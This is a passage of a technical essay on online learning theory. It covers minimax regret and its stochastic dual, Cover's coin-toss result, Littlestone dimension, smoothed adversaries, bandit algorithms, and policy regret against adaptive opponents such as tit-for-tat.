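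None of this helps the chicken. If it followed an expert who predicted food every day, both were wrong once, so its regret is zero. Adding an expert who foresaw the last day would raise the regret to 1, still far below the bound. In the theorem, each round's loss is between 0 and 1, but the chicken's last round mattered more than all the others together. Extending the scale to include that loss would increase the guaranteed regret in the same proportion.

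## Does the worst-case guarantee do without probability, and what does it cost?

The guarantee for exponential weights assumes nothing about how nature chooses the outcomes. Probability returns when we ask how small such a guarantee can be, because the best regret any learner can guarantee equals the regret that a learner would have against the hardest random process, even knowing that process. With a few experts, the hardest process causes little more regret than fair coin tosses. With some very simple infinite classes of hypotheses, no learner can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero unless nature's choices are restricted.

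### Swapping the order of moves

Write ℓ(f, z) for the loss of act f when the outcome is z, and q_t for the learner's probabilities in round t. If both players play as well as they can, the expected regret after T rounds is the value of the game:

V_T = min over q₁ of max over z₁ of … min over q_T of max over z_T of E[Σ ℓ(f_t, z_t) − min over f of Σ ℓ(f, z_t)].

In this form the learner always moves first. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) reversed the order for convex losses by applying the minimax theorem one round at a time, starting from the last.

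1. Let nature choose a distribution p_T for the last outcome instead of the outcome itself. This changes nothing, because nature can put all the probability on the worst outcome.
2. The expected regret is now linear in q_T and linear in p_T. By the minimax theorem, nature may announce p_T first and let the learner reply.
3. A learner who knows p_T plays the act with the smallest expected loss. The comparator's total does not depend on this choice.
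4. What remains is a number that depends only on the first T − 1 rounds. Go back one round and repeat.

At the end, nature has a distribution for each round that may depend on the earlier outcomes. Together these form a joint distribution P for the whole sequence, and

The minimax regret over T rounds is V_T = max over P of E[Σ min over f of E(ℓ(f, z_t) given the earlier outcomes) − min over f of Σ ℓ(f, z_t)], where P ranges over joint distributions of the outcomes z_1, …, z_T and ℓ(f, z_t) is the loss of action f in round t. The first term adds up the smallest expected loss in each round given the earlier outcomes, and the second is the total loss of the best fixed action in hindsight.

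*Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) applies the same argument to learners who randomize, so the losses need not be convex. With one round and the A/B table, the formula gives Savage's minimax regret. If state 2 has probability 2/3, both acts have an expected loss of 6⅔, the better act in hindsight loses 4⅔ on average, and the difference is 2.

So P is a least favourable prior for the whole game, and the learner's guarantee holds whether or not nature follows it. P does not depend on what the learner does, because later moves cannot change the losses already incurred. Nature therefore gains nothing by observing the moves of a learner who plays optimally.

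Knowing P does not bring the regret down to zero, because the learner can only play the act that is best on average given the past, whereas the comparator is whichever act happened to do best, partly by luck. Nature's best choice is a process in which luck matters as much as possible, but in many processes it matters little. Abernethy and colleagues give an example where the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance between the guess and the true number. If the true number drifts steadily from 0 to 1, a learner who knows this loses almost nothing, while the best fixed guess loses about 1/4 per round, so the regret is about −2,500 after 10,000 rounds. If the process is a sequence of independent draws from one distribution, the regret is never negative.

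The equality also holds when the learner sees only part of the outcome, as in a bandit problem, where it sees only the loss of the act it chose. For these and similar games, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, proved that the minimax regret equals the worst Bayesian regret over all priors on sequences. They also bounded the Bayesian regret under every prior by √(2NT) for N acts. Some learner therefore has this guarantee without a prior, although the proof doesn't construct that learner. For ten acts and 10,000 rounds the bound is 447, compared with 107 for exponential weights when the learner sees every loss.

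### Fair coins and Cover's theorem

Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and we count mistakes. Nature can cause almost no regret with a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.6. A learner who knows this probability predicts 1 every time, and over 10,000 tosses the expert who does the same is almost certainly the better one. With a fair coin, every learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average. But the number of 1s typically differs from 5,000 by about 40, and the expert who predicts the more frequent outcome makes that many fewer mistakes. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) gives the exact average regret as half the expected distance between the start and end of a random walk of T steps. For large T this is close to √(T/(2π)), which is 39.9 for T = 10,000.

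No learner can therefore guarantee a regret below 39.9, which Cover's exact 1965 solution attains. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016) state Cover's result more generally in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning*. Let φ(y) be the fraction of mistakes tolerated on each sequence y of T zeros and ones, and suppose that changing one outcome never changes φ by more than 1/T. Then some randomized learner has an expected fraction of mistakes of exactly φ(y) on every y if and only if φ averages 1/2 over fair coin tosses.

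The "only if" part is easy, since every learner is wrong half the time on fair coin tosses. For the other direction, let Φ be the expected value of φ when the past is fixed and fair coins decide the rest of the game. In each round, write Φ₀ and Φ₁ for the values that Φ would take after an outcome of 0 or 1. The learner predicts 1 with probability

1/2 + (T/2)(Φ₀ − Φ₁),

which lies between 0 and 1 because of the condition on φ. Before the outcome, Φ is the average of Φ₀ and Φ₁. A line of algebra then shows that the learner's expected loss in the round is 1/2 plus T times the change in Φ, whichever outcome occurs. Over the whole game the changes add up to φ(y) minus the average of φ. If that average is 1/2, the expected number of mistakes is T × φ(y).

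For the two constant experts, φ(y) can be the better expert's fraction of mistakes plus a constant just large enough to bring the average of φ to 1/2. The learner then imagines that fair coins decide all the rounds after the present one, and predicts 1 with the probability that 1 will be in the majority among the past and imagined outcomes, counting a tie as half. If 1 is ahead by 50 with 2,500 imagined tosses to come, this probability is about 84 per cent. In a game of three rounds, the learner starts at 1/2 and repeats the first outcome with probability 3/4. In the last round, it predicts the leading outcome if the lead is two and tosses a fair coin if the outcomes are tied.

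| Outcomes | Learner's expected mistakes | Better expert's mistakes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The four sequences that start with 0 give the same numbers, so regret is 0.75 whatever nature does. This is half the average distance between the start and end of a three-step random walk. Rakhlin and Sridharan stress that the imagined coins are "purely an outcome of the minimax analysis", and that the argument does not require the real sequence to be random.

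Coin tosses also show why no learner can improve much on exponential weights when there are many experts. Suppose nature tosses a separate fair coin for each expert in each round to set that expert's loss to 0 or 1. Every learner's expected loss is then T/2. After 10,000 rounds, the luckiest of ten experts beats this by about 77 on average, so the exponential weights guarantee of 107 is at most about 30 above the best possible. As N and T grow, the luckiest expert's advantage approaches √((T ln N)/2), which is exactly the bound for exponential weights. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1999), in *On prediction of individual sequences*, showed that coin tosses determine the minimax regret for any set of experts who ignore past outcomes.

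How much regret comes from luck depends on the shape of the loss. Let Φ(p) now be the smallest expected loss in one round when a 1 has probability p. For independent tosses, Abernethy and colleagues show that the regret is T times the difference between Φ(p) and the expected value of Φ at the observed frequency. Under zero-one loss, Φ is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which has a sharp peak at 1/2. Under squared error, Φ is p(1 − p), which is nearly flat at the top, so small deviations from 1/2 lower it much less. If the comparator is the best constant forecast, a fair coin then produces a regret of 1/4, however long the game lasts.

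Nature can force more regret under squared error, but not with independent tosses. It can draw the coin's bias at random between 0 and 1, keep it secret and then toss. The informed learner knows how nature drew the bias but has to estimate it from the outcomes, so its regret grows as about (ln T)/6 and totals 1.6 after 10,000 rounds. Abernethy and colleagues prove that regret grows at most logarithmically for every loss with enough curvature, and that quadratic losses reach this rate.

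### A class too rich for hindsight

A hypothesis here assigns one of two labels to each question x. In each round, nature poses a question, the learner predicts its label, and nature reveals the correct one. The comparator is the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes among those in a class F. Since F may be infinite, we cannot use ln N to bound the regret.

Rakhlin and colleagues replaced ln N with a measure of how well the class can fit coin tosses in hindsight. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let fair coins ε₁, …, ε_T decide them. Nature prepares a tree of questions: one for the first round, two for the second depending on how the first coin lands, four for the third, and so on. The sequential Rademacher complexity of F is

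R = max over trees of E[max over f in F of (1/T) Σ ε_t f(x_t)].

The sum contributes 0 if the best hypothesis matches half of the tosses and 1 if it matches all of them. The coins come from symmetrization, which compares each outcome with a second draw from the same distribution. Either draw could have been the real one, so a coin can decide between them, and the coins end up as the only randomness left. The resulting bounds put the best guaranteed regret, counted in mistakes, between T × R/2 and T × R. For the two constant experts, it equals the lower bound, which is 39.9. According to *Online Learning* (2011), when the questions are independent draws from one distribution, the corresponding measure is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of statistics. The method does not by itself yield an algorithm. Rakhlin and colleagues used it to prove that neural networks with bounded weights are learnable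 in the adversarial game before anyone had an algorithm that learns them.

For two labels there is a simpler test, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. Suppose that doses of a drug range from 0 to 1, and that every dose up to some unknown threshold θ is safe while every larger one is unsafe. Nature asks about the dose 1/2. If the answer is "unsafe" it asks next about 1/4, and if the answer is "safe" it asks about 3/4. Some threshold agrees with each of the four possible pairs of answers:

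- unsafe, unsafe: θ = 0.1
- unsafe, safe: θ = 0.3
- safe, unsafe: θ = 0.6
- safe, safe: θ = 0.9

A class shatters a tree of questions if, as here, every path through the tree has a hypothesis in the class that agrees with all the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the depth of the deepest tree it shatters.

If the dimension is d, nature can contradict a deterministic learner d times in a row and still leave some hypothesis that has been right every time. Littlestone's algorithm makes at most d mistakes when some hypothesis is always right. It keeps every hypothesis that has been right so far and predicts the label that would leave the set with the larger dimension. The two possible remaining sets cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the current question would make a shattered tree of depth d + 1. So every mistake lowers the dimension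 by at least 1.

When no hypothesis is perfect, the minimax regret is at least of order √(dT). Rakhlin and colleagues give an upper bound with an extra factor of √(log T), which Noga Alon and colleagues removed in 2021. A class of infinite dimension is not learnable.

Thresholds are such a class. Nature can keep halving the interval of possible thresholds forever by asking about its midpoint and letting a fair coin decide each answer. The hardest random process is again a run of coin tosses, but here some threshold chosen in hindsight fits every toss. Over 10,000 rounds, every learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average, while that threshold makes none.

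If the doses are independent draws from one distribution, the same class is about as easy to learn as any. Suppose the learner calls a dose safe only if a dose at least as large has already proved safe. It then errs in round t only when the new dose is the largest safe one so far. Each of the t doses is equally likely to be the largest safe one, because they all come from the same distribution, so the chance of an error is at most 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds this adds up to fewer than 10 expected mistakes. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution.

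The corresponding measure for independent data is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. It is the largest number of questions, fixed in advance, for which every combination of answers matches some member of the class. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold makes the dose 1/4 unsafe and the dose 3/4 safe. In the tree, the second question depends on the first answer, so such impossible combinations never arise.

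Nature also needs unlimited precision to do this, because after 100 rounds its doses differ by less than 10⁻³⁰. If only 1,023 doses are possible, the Littlestone dimension is 10. Rakhlin and colleagues show that the class also becomes learnable against an unrestricted adversary if the label declines from 1 to 0 along a ramp of fixed slope instead of dropping at a single point.

### Smoothed adversaries

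In each round, a smoothed adversary chooses a distribution based on what has happened so far, and the question is a random draw from it. The distribution's density may be at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution. Liu and Roy (2026) explain in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* that σ = 1 gives independent draws from the base distribution, and that the adversary has more freedom as σ falls and is unrestricted at σ = 0.

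With a uniform base distribution and σ = 0.01, nature can make a narrow range of doses up to 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. After 14 halvings, the interval of possible thresholds is so narrow that each round's dose has at most a 0.6 per cent chance of landing in it, and the halving strategy stalls.

The learner can now replace the infinite class with a grid of a million equally spaced thresholds. If it runs exponential weights on them, its regret against the best of them is at most 263 over 10,000 rounds. Any other threshold disagrees with its nearest neighbour in the grid only on doses that fall between the two. Each gap in the grid contains at most one dose on average, and with a probability above 99 per cent no gap contains as many as 12. The learner's regret against the best of all thresholds is therefore at most about 275, compared with 5,000 when nature may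 choose the doses. Nature may still choose the labels adversarially.

The same idea works for every class of finite VC dimension d. If the learner knows the base distribution, the minimax regret is of order √(dT log T · log(T/σ)). *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) describes this rate as tight up to factors of log T. A learner that doesn't know the base distribution doesn't know where to place its grid, and its regret can be much higher. For predicting numbers under squared error, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, prove a rate of order √((1/σ − 1)dT), up to logarithms, where d is a version of the VC dimension for numerical predictions. They also prove that no learner can do better in general. In a game of 10,000 rounds, lowering σ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the rate for a known base by 18 per cent and the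 rate for an unknown base about tenfold.

Chen and Yu find that, for linear predictors with two or more coefficients, regret grows only logarithmically with T if the questions are independent draws from one distribution, but grows as √T if nature may deviate from that distribution at all. They prove that this rate is attainable using an algorithm that is impractical to run, because a game of ten rounds already needs 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, experts. They mention a concurrent method that needs only one weighted fit to past data per round, but its guarantee is worse by a factor of √d.

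Log loss is harder to handle because the loss from a single confident mistake can be arbitrarily large. Liu and Roy keep the learner's probabilities away from zero and obtain regret of order √(dT/σ) for many infinite classes with an unknown base, where d again measures the size of the class. But they assume that the labels come from one of the hypotheses. They also show that not knowing the base unavoidably increases regret here too.

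*Learning with Simulators* (2026) restricts nature in another way, by assuming that the learner has access to an approximate simulator of the process that generates the questions. The process may then depend strongly on its own past, which a limit on each round's density would often rule out. However, the results generally do not cover adversarial labels.

### One algorithm for random and adversarial worlds

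A learner who prepares for the worst may lose more than necessary when nature is not adversarial. Suppose that act A loses 1 with probability 0.4 in each round and act B with probability 0.6, independently. Playing whichever act has lost less so far loses about 1.3 more than always playing A, however long the game lasts. Exponential weights, with its learning rate set for 10,000 adversarial rounds, shifts towards A so slowly that it loses about 30 more than always playing A. But the first strategy fails against an adversary, as it did in the A/B table.

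A best-of-both-worlds algorithm does well whether nature is adversarial or random, without knowing which. Most of the work concerns bandit problems, where acts are called arms. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) defines the guarantee as regret of order √T if nature is adversarial and of order ln T if the losses are independent draws from fixed distributions. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) starts its history with Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins, whose 2012 algorithm tests whether the losses still look random.

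The later algorithm Tsallis-INF needs no test. It lowers an arm's probability with the square of its lag behind the leader rather than exponentially. If an arm is worse by Δ per round, its probability after t rounds is of order 1/(Δ²t). Each play adds Δ to the expected regret, so the arm's total contribution over T rounds is of order (ln T)/Δ. The learner still plays the arm often enough to notice if nature's behavior changes.

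*Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) strengthens the guarantee for adversarial losses while keeping the logarithmic guarantee for random losses. With K arms, the leading term of its regret bound is of order √(K L*), where L* is the best arm's total loss. If the best of ten arms loses only 100 in T = 10,000 rounds, √(K L*) is about 32, whereas √(KT) is about 316.

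The logarithmic guarantee, however, is for pseudo-regret, the learner's shortfall from the arm with the smallest expected loss, which is an easier comparator than the arm that turned out best. Against a fair coin, every learner and both constant experts make 5,000 mistakes on average, so the learner's pseudo-regret is zero, although its expected regret is 40. *Best of both worlds* (2026) proves that when a learner only has to name the best arm at the end, no single learner attains the optimal error rate for both random and adversarial rewards.

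## What happens when nature reacts to the learner's actions?

When nature reacts to the learner, the learner can have low best-action regret and still do very badly. This regret compares the learner's results with those of the best single action against the moves nature actually made, but nature might have moved differently if the learner had played that action throughout. The learner also often doesn't find out what its other actions would have led to.

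### Learning from one loss per round

The exponential weights update needs the loss of every action, but under bandit feedback the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. Exp3, which Peter Auer and colleagues introduced in 1995, replaces the missing losses with estimates.

Suppose the learner plays action i with probability p_i and the action's loss is ℓ_i. If the learner plays i, the estimate of its loss is ℓ_i/p_i. For every action the learner did not play, the estimate is 0. An action with probability 0.2 and loss 0.6 therefore gets an estimate of 3 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6, the true loss. Each round has four steps:

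1. The learner draws an action from its current probabilities.
2. It sees the loss and divides it by the probability of the action it drew.
3. It multiplies that action's weight by exp(−η × the estimate) and leaves the other weights alone.
4. It divides all weights by their sum to get the next probabilities.

The estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far above 1, so the earlier proof for exponential weights needs a change. That proof lost η²/8 per round because losses lay between 0 and 1. Here we use the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, and the cost per round is η²/2 times the weighted average of the squared estimates. Action i has weight p_i in this average, and its squared estimate is (ℓ_i/p_i)² with probability p_i. Its expected contribution is p_i × p_i × (ℓ_i/p_i)² = ℓ_i², so K actions contribute at most K together. The remaining steps go through as before,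 and

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2 = √(2KT ln K) at the best η.

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds this is 679, while Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that 447 is attainable. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the best possible order as √(KT), so no algorithm can remove the factor √K. The proof allows nature to respond to all the learner's earlier actions, as long as it fixes the current losses before the learner draws an action.

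### When there are too many actions to try

If there are infinitely many actions and their rewards are unrelated, nature can hide the only good action among those the learner has never tried. Adversarial linear bandits exclude this by assuming that reward is linear in the action. Each action is a vector x with D coordinates. In each round nature picks a vector y, which may depend on the whole history but not on the learner's current choice, and the reward is the inner product x·y. The learner sees the reward but not y.

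Suppose a driver passes ten crossings and chooses between two roads at each. There are 1,024 routes but only 20 roads. If a route's travel time is the sum of the times on its roads, 20 numbers determine the times of all routes, and one trip gives information about every route that shares a road with it. To use this information, let S be the average of the matrix xxᵀ under the learner's current probabilities. After playing x and receiving reward r, the learner estimates y as S⁻¹xr. Since r = xᵀy, the average of this estimate is S⁻¹Sy = y, if the learner's actions vary enough for S to have an inverse. The learner can then keep regret to the order of D√T, up to logarithmic factors, however many actions there are.

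y may change arbitrarily between rounds, but the reward must be linear within each round. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that this still requires a simple, unambiguous description of the environment in every trial. For example, if the delay on one road depends on which road the driver came from, the sum of the road delays is wrong, and the estimates for routes not taken may be wrong too.

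### Tit-for-tat

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The learner's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

Nature plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner who always cooperates earns 3 per round, while any learner with sublinear best-action regret earns about 1. To prove this, let C be the number of rounds in which the learner cooperates.

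1. In each of these rounds, defecting would have earned 2 more if the opponent cooperated and 1 more if the opponent defected. Against the opponent's actual moves, constant defection therefore beats the learner by at least C, so best-action regret is at least C.
2. If regret is sublinear, C/T tends to zero, which means that the learner defects in almost every round.
3. The opponent cooperates only in round 1 and after rounds in which the learner cooperated, so in at most C + 1 rounds. The learner earns at most 5 in each of those and at most 1 in each of the others, for a total of at most T + 4(C + 1). It also earns at least 1 whenever it defects, so its total is at least T − C. Its average payoff therefore tends to 1.

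For a learner who randomizes, the same inequalities hold in expectation. The learner can use full-information exponential weights, since it sees the opponent's move and can work out both payoffs. The two payoffs never differ by more than 2, so expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 118. The learner therefore cooperates at most 118 times and earns at most 10,476 in expectation, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 30,000. Steady cooperation nevertheless has a best-action regret of 20,000, because defecting against an opponent who cooperates 10,000 times would earn 50,000, which no strategy can earn against tit-for-tat.

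The same thing happens when two learners play each other. In one version of the game, mutual defection is worth 0.2 to each player and mutual cooperation 0.6. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two players who minimize best-action regret converge on mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each, but their best-action regret grows linearly.

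In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) trace the problem to the comparator. It measures the loss of a fixed action as if the learner had secretly played that action while nature kept reacting to the learner's actual moves. They add that a learner could even keep its regret low by making every action worse. Suppose that after a certain action, nature always makes every action lose 1 in the next round. A learner who repeats that action forever loses almost the maximum, but so does every fixed action in the comparison, so regret stays constant.

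### Policy regret and the first move

Arora and colleagues propose a comparator that counts nature's reactions. Write the loss in round t as f_t(x₁, …, x_t), a function of all the learner's actions so far, and let X₁, …, X_T be the actions the learner actually takes. Then

best-action regret = E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)],

policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

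Policy regret and standard regret agree if nature is oblivious, because the learner's earlier actions don't affect the current loss. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 3T and always defecting earns T + 4, so policy regret compares the learner's total payoff with 3T.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with sublinear policy regret must also have sublinear best-action regret. The inequalities above show that it need not. Against tit-for-tat, the learner's total is at most T + 4(C + 1), so it must cooperate in at least about half of the rounds to earn nearly 3T. Its best-action regret is then at least about T/2, so no learner can make both kinds of regret sublinear against this opponent.

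Policy regret is the more sensible goal, but no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive nature. Arora and colleagues prove this with an example in which the learner's first action determines all later losses. Given any learner, let y be an action that it plays in round 1 with some probability p > 0. Every action has zero loss in round 1. From round 2 on, the loss is 1 per round if the first action was y and 0 otherwise, whatever the learner does later. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is therefore p(T − 1), while playing any other action throughout gives zero loss. With two actions, we can choose y so that p is at least 1/2, and policy regret over 10,000 rounds is then at least 4,999. Best-action regret is zero, since all actions have the same loss in every round.

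This can happen even if nature doesn't know the learner's algorithm. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible environments. In one, the first action A leads to "Heaven", where losses are minimal forever, and B leads to "Hell", where they are maximal. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. A learner who starts with A with probability p has regret proportional to 1 − p in the first environment and to p in the second, so in one of them it has at least half of the largest possible regret. Knowing that one of the two hypotheses is true doesn't help, because the learner can find out which one only by making an irreversible move.

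The essay calls such actions traps and says that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do about them. Learning theorists usually exclude traps by assumption. One common assumption is that the environment has finitely many hidden states and the learner can eventually get from any of them to any other.

Nature with unlimited memory can defeat a particular algorithm even without a trap. Arora and colleagues let nature run a copy of Exp3 on the learner's record and set each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 gives it. If the learner also uses Exp3, its expected loss each round is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 1/K for K actions. With ten actions, that adds up to at least 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. But if the learner played one action throughout, nature's copy would keep lowering that action's probability, and so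 its loss. With the learning rate that gives the bound of 679, the learner's total loss would be only about 16.

### Nature with a short memory

The impossibility proof fails if the losses nature assigns depend only on the current action and the previous m actions (m = 1 for tit-for-tat). Arora and colleagues show how to convert any bandit algorithm with sublinear best-action regret into one with sublinear policy regret in this case. The new algorithm divides the game into batches of τ rounds, plays a single action throughout each batch, and gives the original algorithm only the batch's average loss.

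Batches of ten rounds change what the learner sees of tit-for-tat:

| Payoff over ten rounds | After a cooperative batch | After a defecting batch |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 30 | 27 |
| Learner defects | 14 | 10 |

Cooperation now earns more in either column, so a learner who minimizes best-action regret over batches learns to cooperate.

In general, only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect the previous batch's action. After that, nature responds exactly as it would have if the learner had always played the present action. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, then

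policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

As the batch length τ grows, the first term grows because the learner has fewer chances to learn, and the second shrinks because the learner changes its action less often. Arora and colleagues use an Exp3 bound of √(7KT ln K) and balance the two terms to get policy regret of order T^(2/3). The learner doesn't need to know m. For tit-for-tat, the formula guarantees an average payoff of about 2 over 10,000 rounds and about 2.8 over a million.

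T^(2/3) is the best possible rate. Arora and colleagues had no lower bound, but *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) proves that no bandit learner can guarantee regret below order T^(2/3), even with two actions, if switching actions adds 1 to its loss. Nature only has to remember the learner's previous action to impose this switching cost. In the proof, the losses of both actions follow the same random walk, except that one action's loss is always lower by T^(−1/3). A learner who stays with one action sees only the steps of the walk, so it can learn about the gap only by switching. Because the steps are noisy, it needs about T^(2/3) switches to detect so small a gap. Those switches add about T^(2/3) to its loss, but without them it can lose T^(−1/3) in each of T rounds, which also adds up to T^(2/3).

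These losses could drift slightly outside a fixed range. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) extended the result to losses between 0 and 1, with a best rate of K^(1/3)T^(2/3) up to logarithms. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (November 2026) settled the logarithmic factor for a fixed number of actions, where the best rate is (T/ln T)^(2/3). A learner who sees all the losses can compare actions without switching, and so can keep its regret to order √T despite the switching costs.

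Even a short memory can do lasting harm when nature also remembers its own moves. For example, an opponent might cooperate in the first round, and afterwards only if both players cooperated in the round before. It looks back just one round, but after a single defection by the learner it defects forever, because each of its own defections causes the next. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore require that the influence of the distant past fade exponentially. Their comparator may be a strategy that responds to the history, such as tit-for-tat, and may change over time. They prove that regret against it cannot be sublinear in general unless the comparator changes slowly and both it and the opponents have imperfect memories.

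The rate can improve to √T if the opponent's way of reacting stays the same. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies games in which the opponent's behavior is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies, and similar policies provoke similar responses. The learner follows one policy for a long stretch and abandons it early only if the data contradict the model used to choose it. It changes policy so rarely that the regret from the opponent's adjustments grows only logarithmically with T. In the switching-cost problem, by contrast, nature may change the losses of both actions arbitrarily.

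### Giving an expert time

Daniela Pucci de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo studied the problem earlier in the setting of expert advice, with tit-for-tat as a motivating example. Their "strategic experts" method follows a chosen expert for many consecutive rounds and judges it by the learner's reward over that trial. The trials get longer as the game goes on because the learner cannot know in advance how long nature takes to respond. For example, if an opponent returned to cooperation only after 50 cooperative moves, a cooperative expert would look bad in any 20-round trial.

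De Farias and Megiddo proved that the learner's average payoff eventually matches the best expert's, but gave no rate. They also assumed, as Arora and colleagues point out, that the learner can discover the true value of any constant action by repeating it long enough, starting at any point in the game. Irreversible moves violate this assumption. For example, after the fatal first move in the impossibility proof, no amount of repetition reveals that another action would have incurred no loss if played from the start.

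In 2005 Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter extended the idea to an infinite list of experts in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*. The learner adds random numbers to the experts' estimated totals, much as Hannan did, and usually follows the expert with the best result, but sometimes tries another. Experts with small prior weights enter later, because trying them at the start would make the loss estimates too large. The average shortfall after t rounds is of order t^(−1/10), which the method can improve to nearly t^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, reducing the shortfall to 0.1 takes ten billion rounds at the first rate and about a thousand at the second.

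For games with two actions per player, *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* uses 16 experts. Each expert is a rule that chooses a move based on both players' moves in the previous round. There are four possible pairs of previous moves and two possible responses to each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 rules, including tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection.

### The combination lock

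Nature can also react within a round when the round has several steps. In a Markov game, the learner and an opponent act at each step, and their actions determine the learner's reward and the next state. Each round is an episode of H steps, after which the game starts again. The game is called unknown, or uninformed, if the learner sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions. The comparator for best-action regret is the best fixed policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state at each step.

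Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that this regret can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Their proof uses a kind of combination lock. Each step has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. A secret string of H bits, the same in every episode, determines which action is correct in each state. The learner raises its chance of a reward at the end of the episode only if it chooses the correct action at every step.

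The opponent arranges the transitions so that the next state looks like a fair coin toss whether the learner's action was right or wrong. The states therefore reveal nothing about the secret, and the learner must judge a whole combination by a noisy reward at the end. This is a bandit problem with 2^H arms. Over T episodes, every learner may have regret of order

min(√(2^H × T), T).

With 20 steps there are about a million combinations, and regret grows linearly until there have been roughly that many episodes. The opponent needs only four actions per step to cause this, and it doesn't react to earlier episodes. The regret is linear because the learner gets only bandit feedback. If it could see after every episode what each of the 4²⁰ possible policies would have earned, exponential weights would keep its regret over 10,000 episodes below 373, although storing the trillion weights would be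 infeasible.

Tian and colleagues therefore replaced the comparator with the game's value, the expected reward that the learner could guarantee against any opponent if it knew the game. In the lock game, the opponent could make every combination fail, so the value is the lower of the two expected rewards, and every learner attains it. In general, their algorithm runs a bandit learner similar to Exp3 in each state. The algorithm counts the estimated future reward as part of the payoff and gives more weight to recent episodes in case the opponent has changed. Regret against the value is of order T^(2/3), regardless of how many actions the opponent has. Appel and Kosoy cite the lower bound as their reason for using a similar comparator, and improve the rate to √T.

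The game's value is an easy target if the opponent plays badly. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) proposes a stricter target, the value of the game when the opponent may use only the moves it made in each state. If the opponent never changes its policy, this target equals the reward of the best response to that policy, and regret against the target equals best-action regret.

Algorithms that learn separately in each state have trouble with this comparator when the opponent changes. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. Suppose that over a million episodes, a state at the second step gives no loss until the last 10,000 episodes, when it gives a loss of 1 each time. The running average of its loss never exceeds 0.01, so the learner at the first step counts a total loss of at most 100,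 when the true total is 10,000. Liu and colleagues avoid this lag by weighing many complete guesses about future losses against each other, and attain a rate of √T against any opponent. But the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of states, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do as well.

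## How can probability be built from betting, without a probability measure?

Probability can be defined as a price. If a bettor who starts with 1/4, and never risks going into debt, can be sure of having 1 when an event happens, then the event's probability is at most 1/4. Shafer and Vovk build a theory on this idea. They add a bettor, Skeptic, to the game between learner and nature, and turn the laws of probability into theorems about how rich Skeptic can become. The standard theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov put in its modern form in 1933, starts from a probability measure, which assigns probabilities to all events at once. The betting approach grew out of a 1930s dispute about random sequences, in which Wald defended the opposing side.

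### Wald's random sequences and Ville's objection

In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that probability theory should study random sequences, as geometry studies lines and planes. He called such a sequence a collective and gave two axioms, which for coin tosses amount to this:

- The share of heads converges to a limit.
- The share converges to the same limit in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. A selection rule decides whether to include a toss by looking only at earlier tosses.

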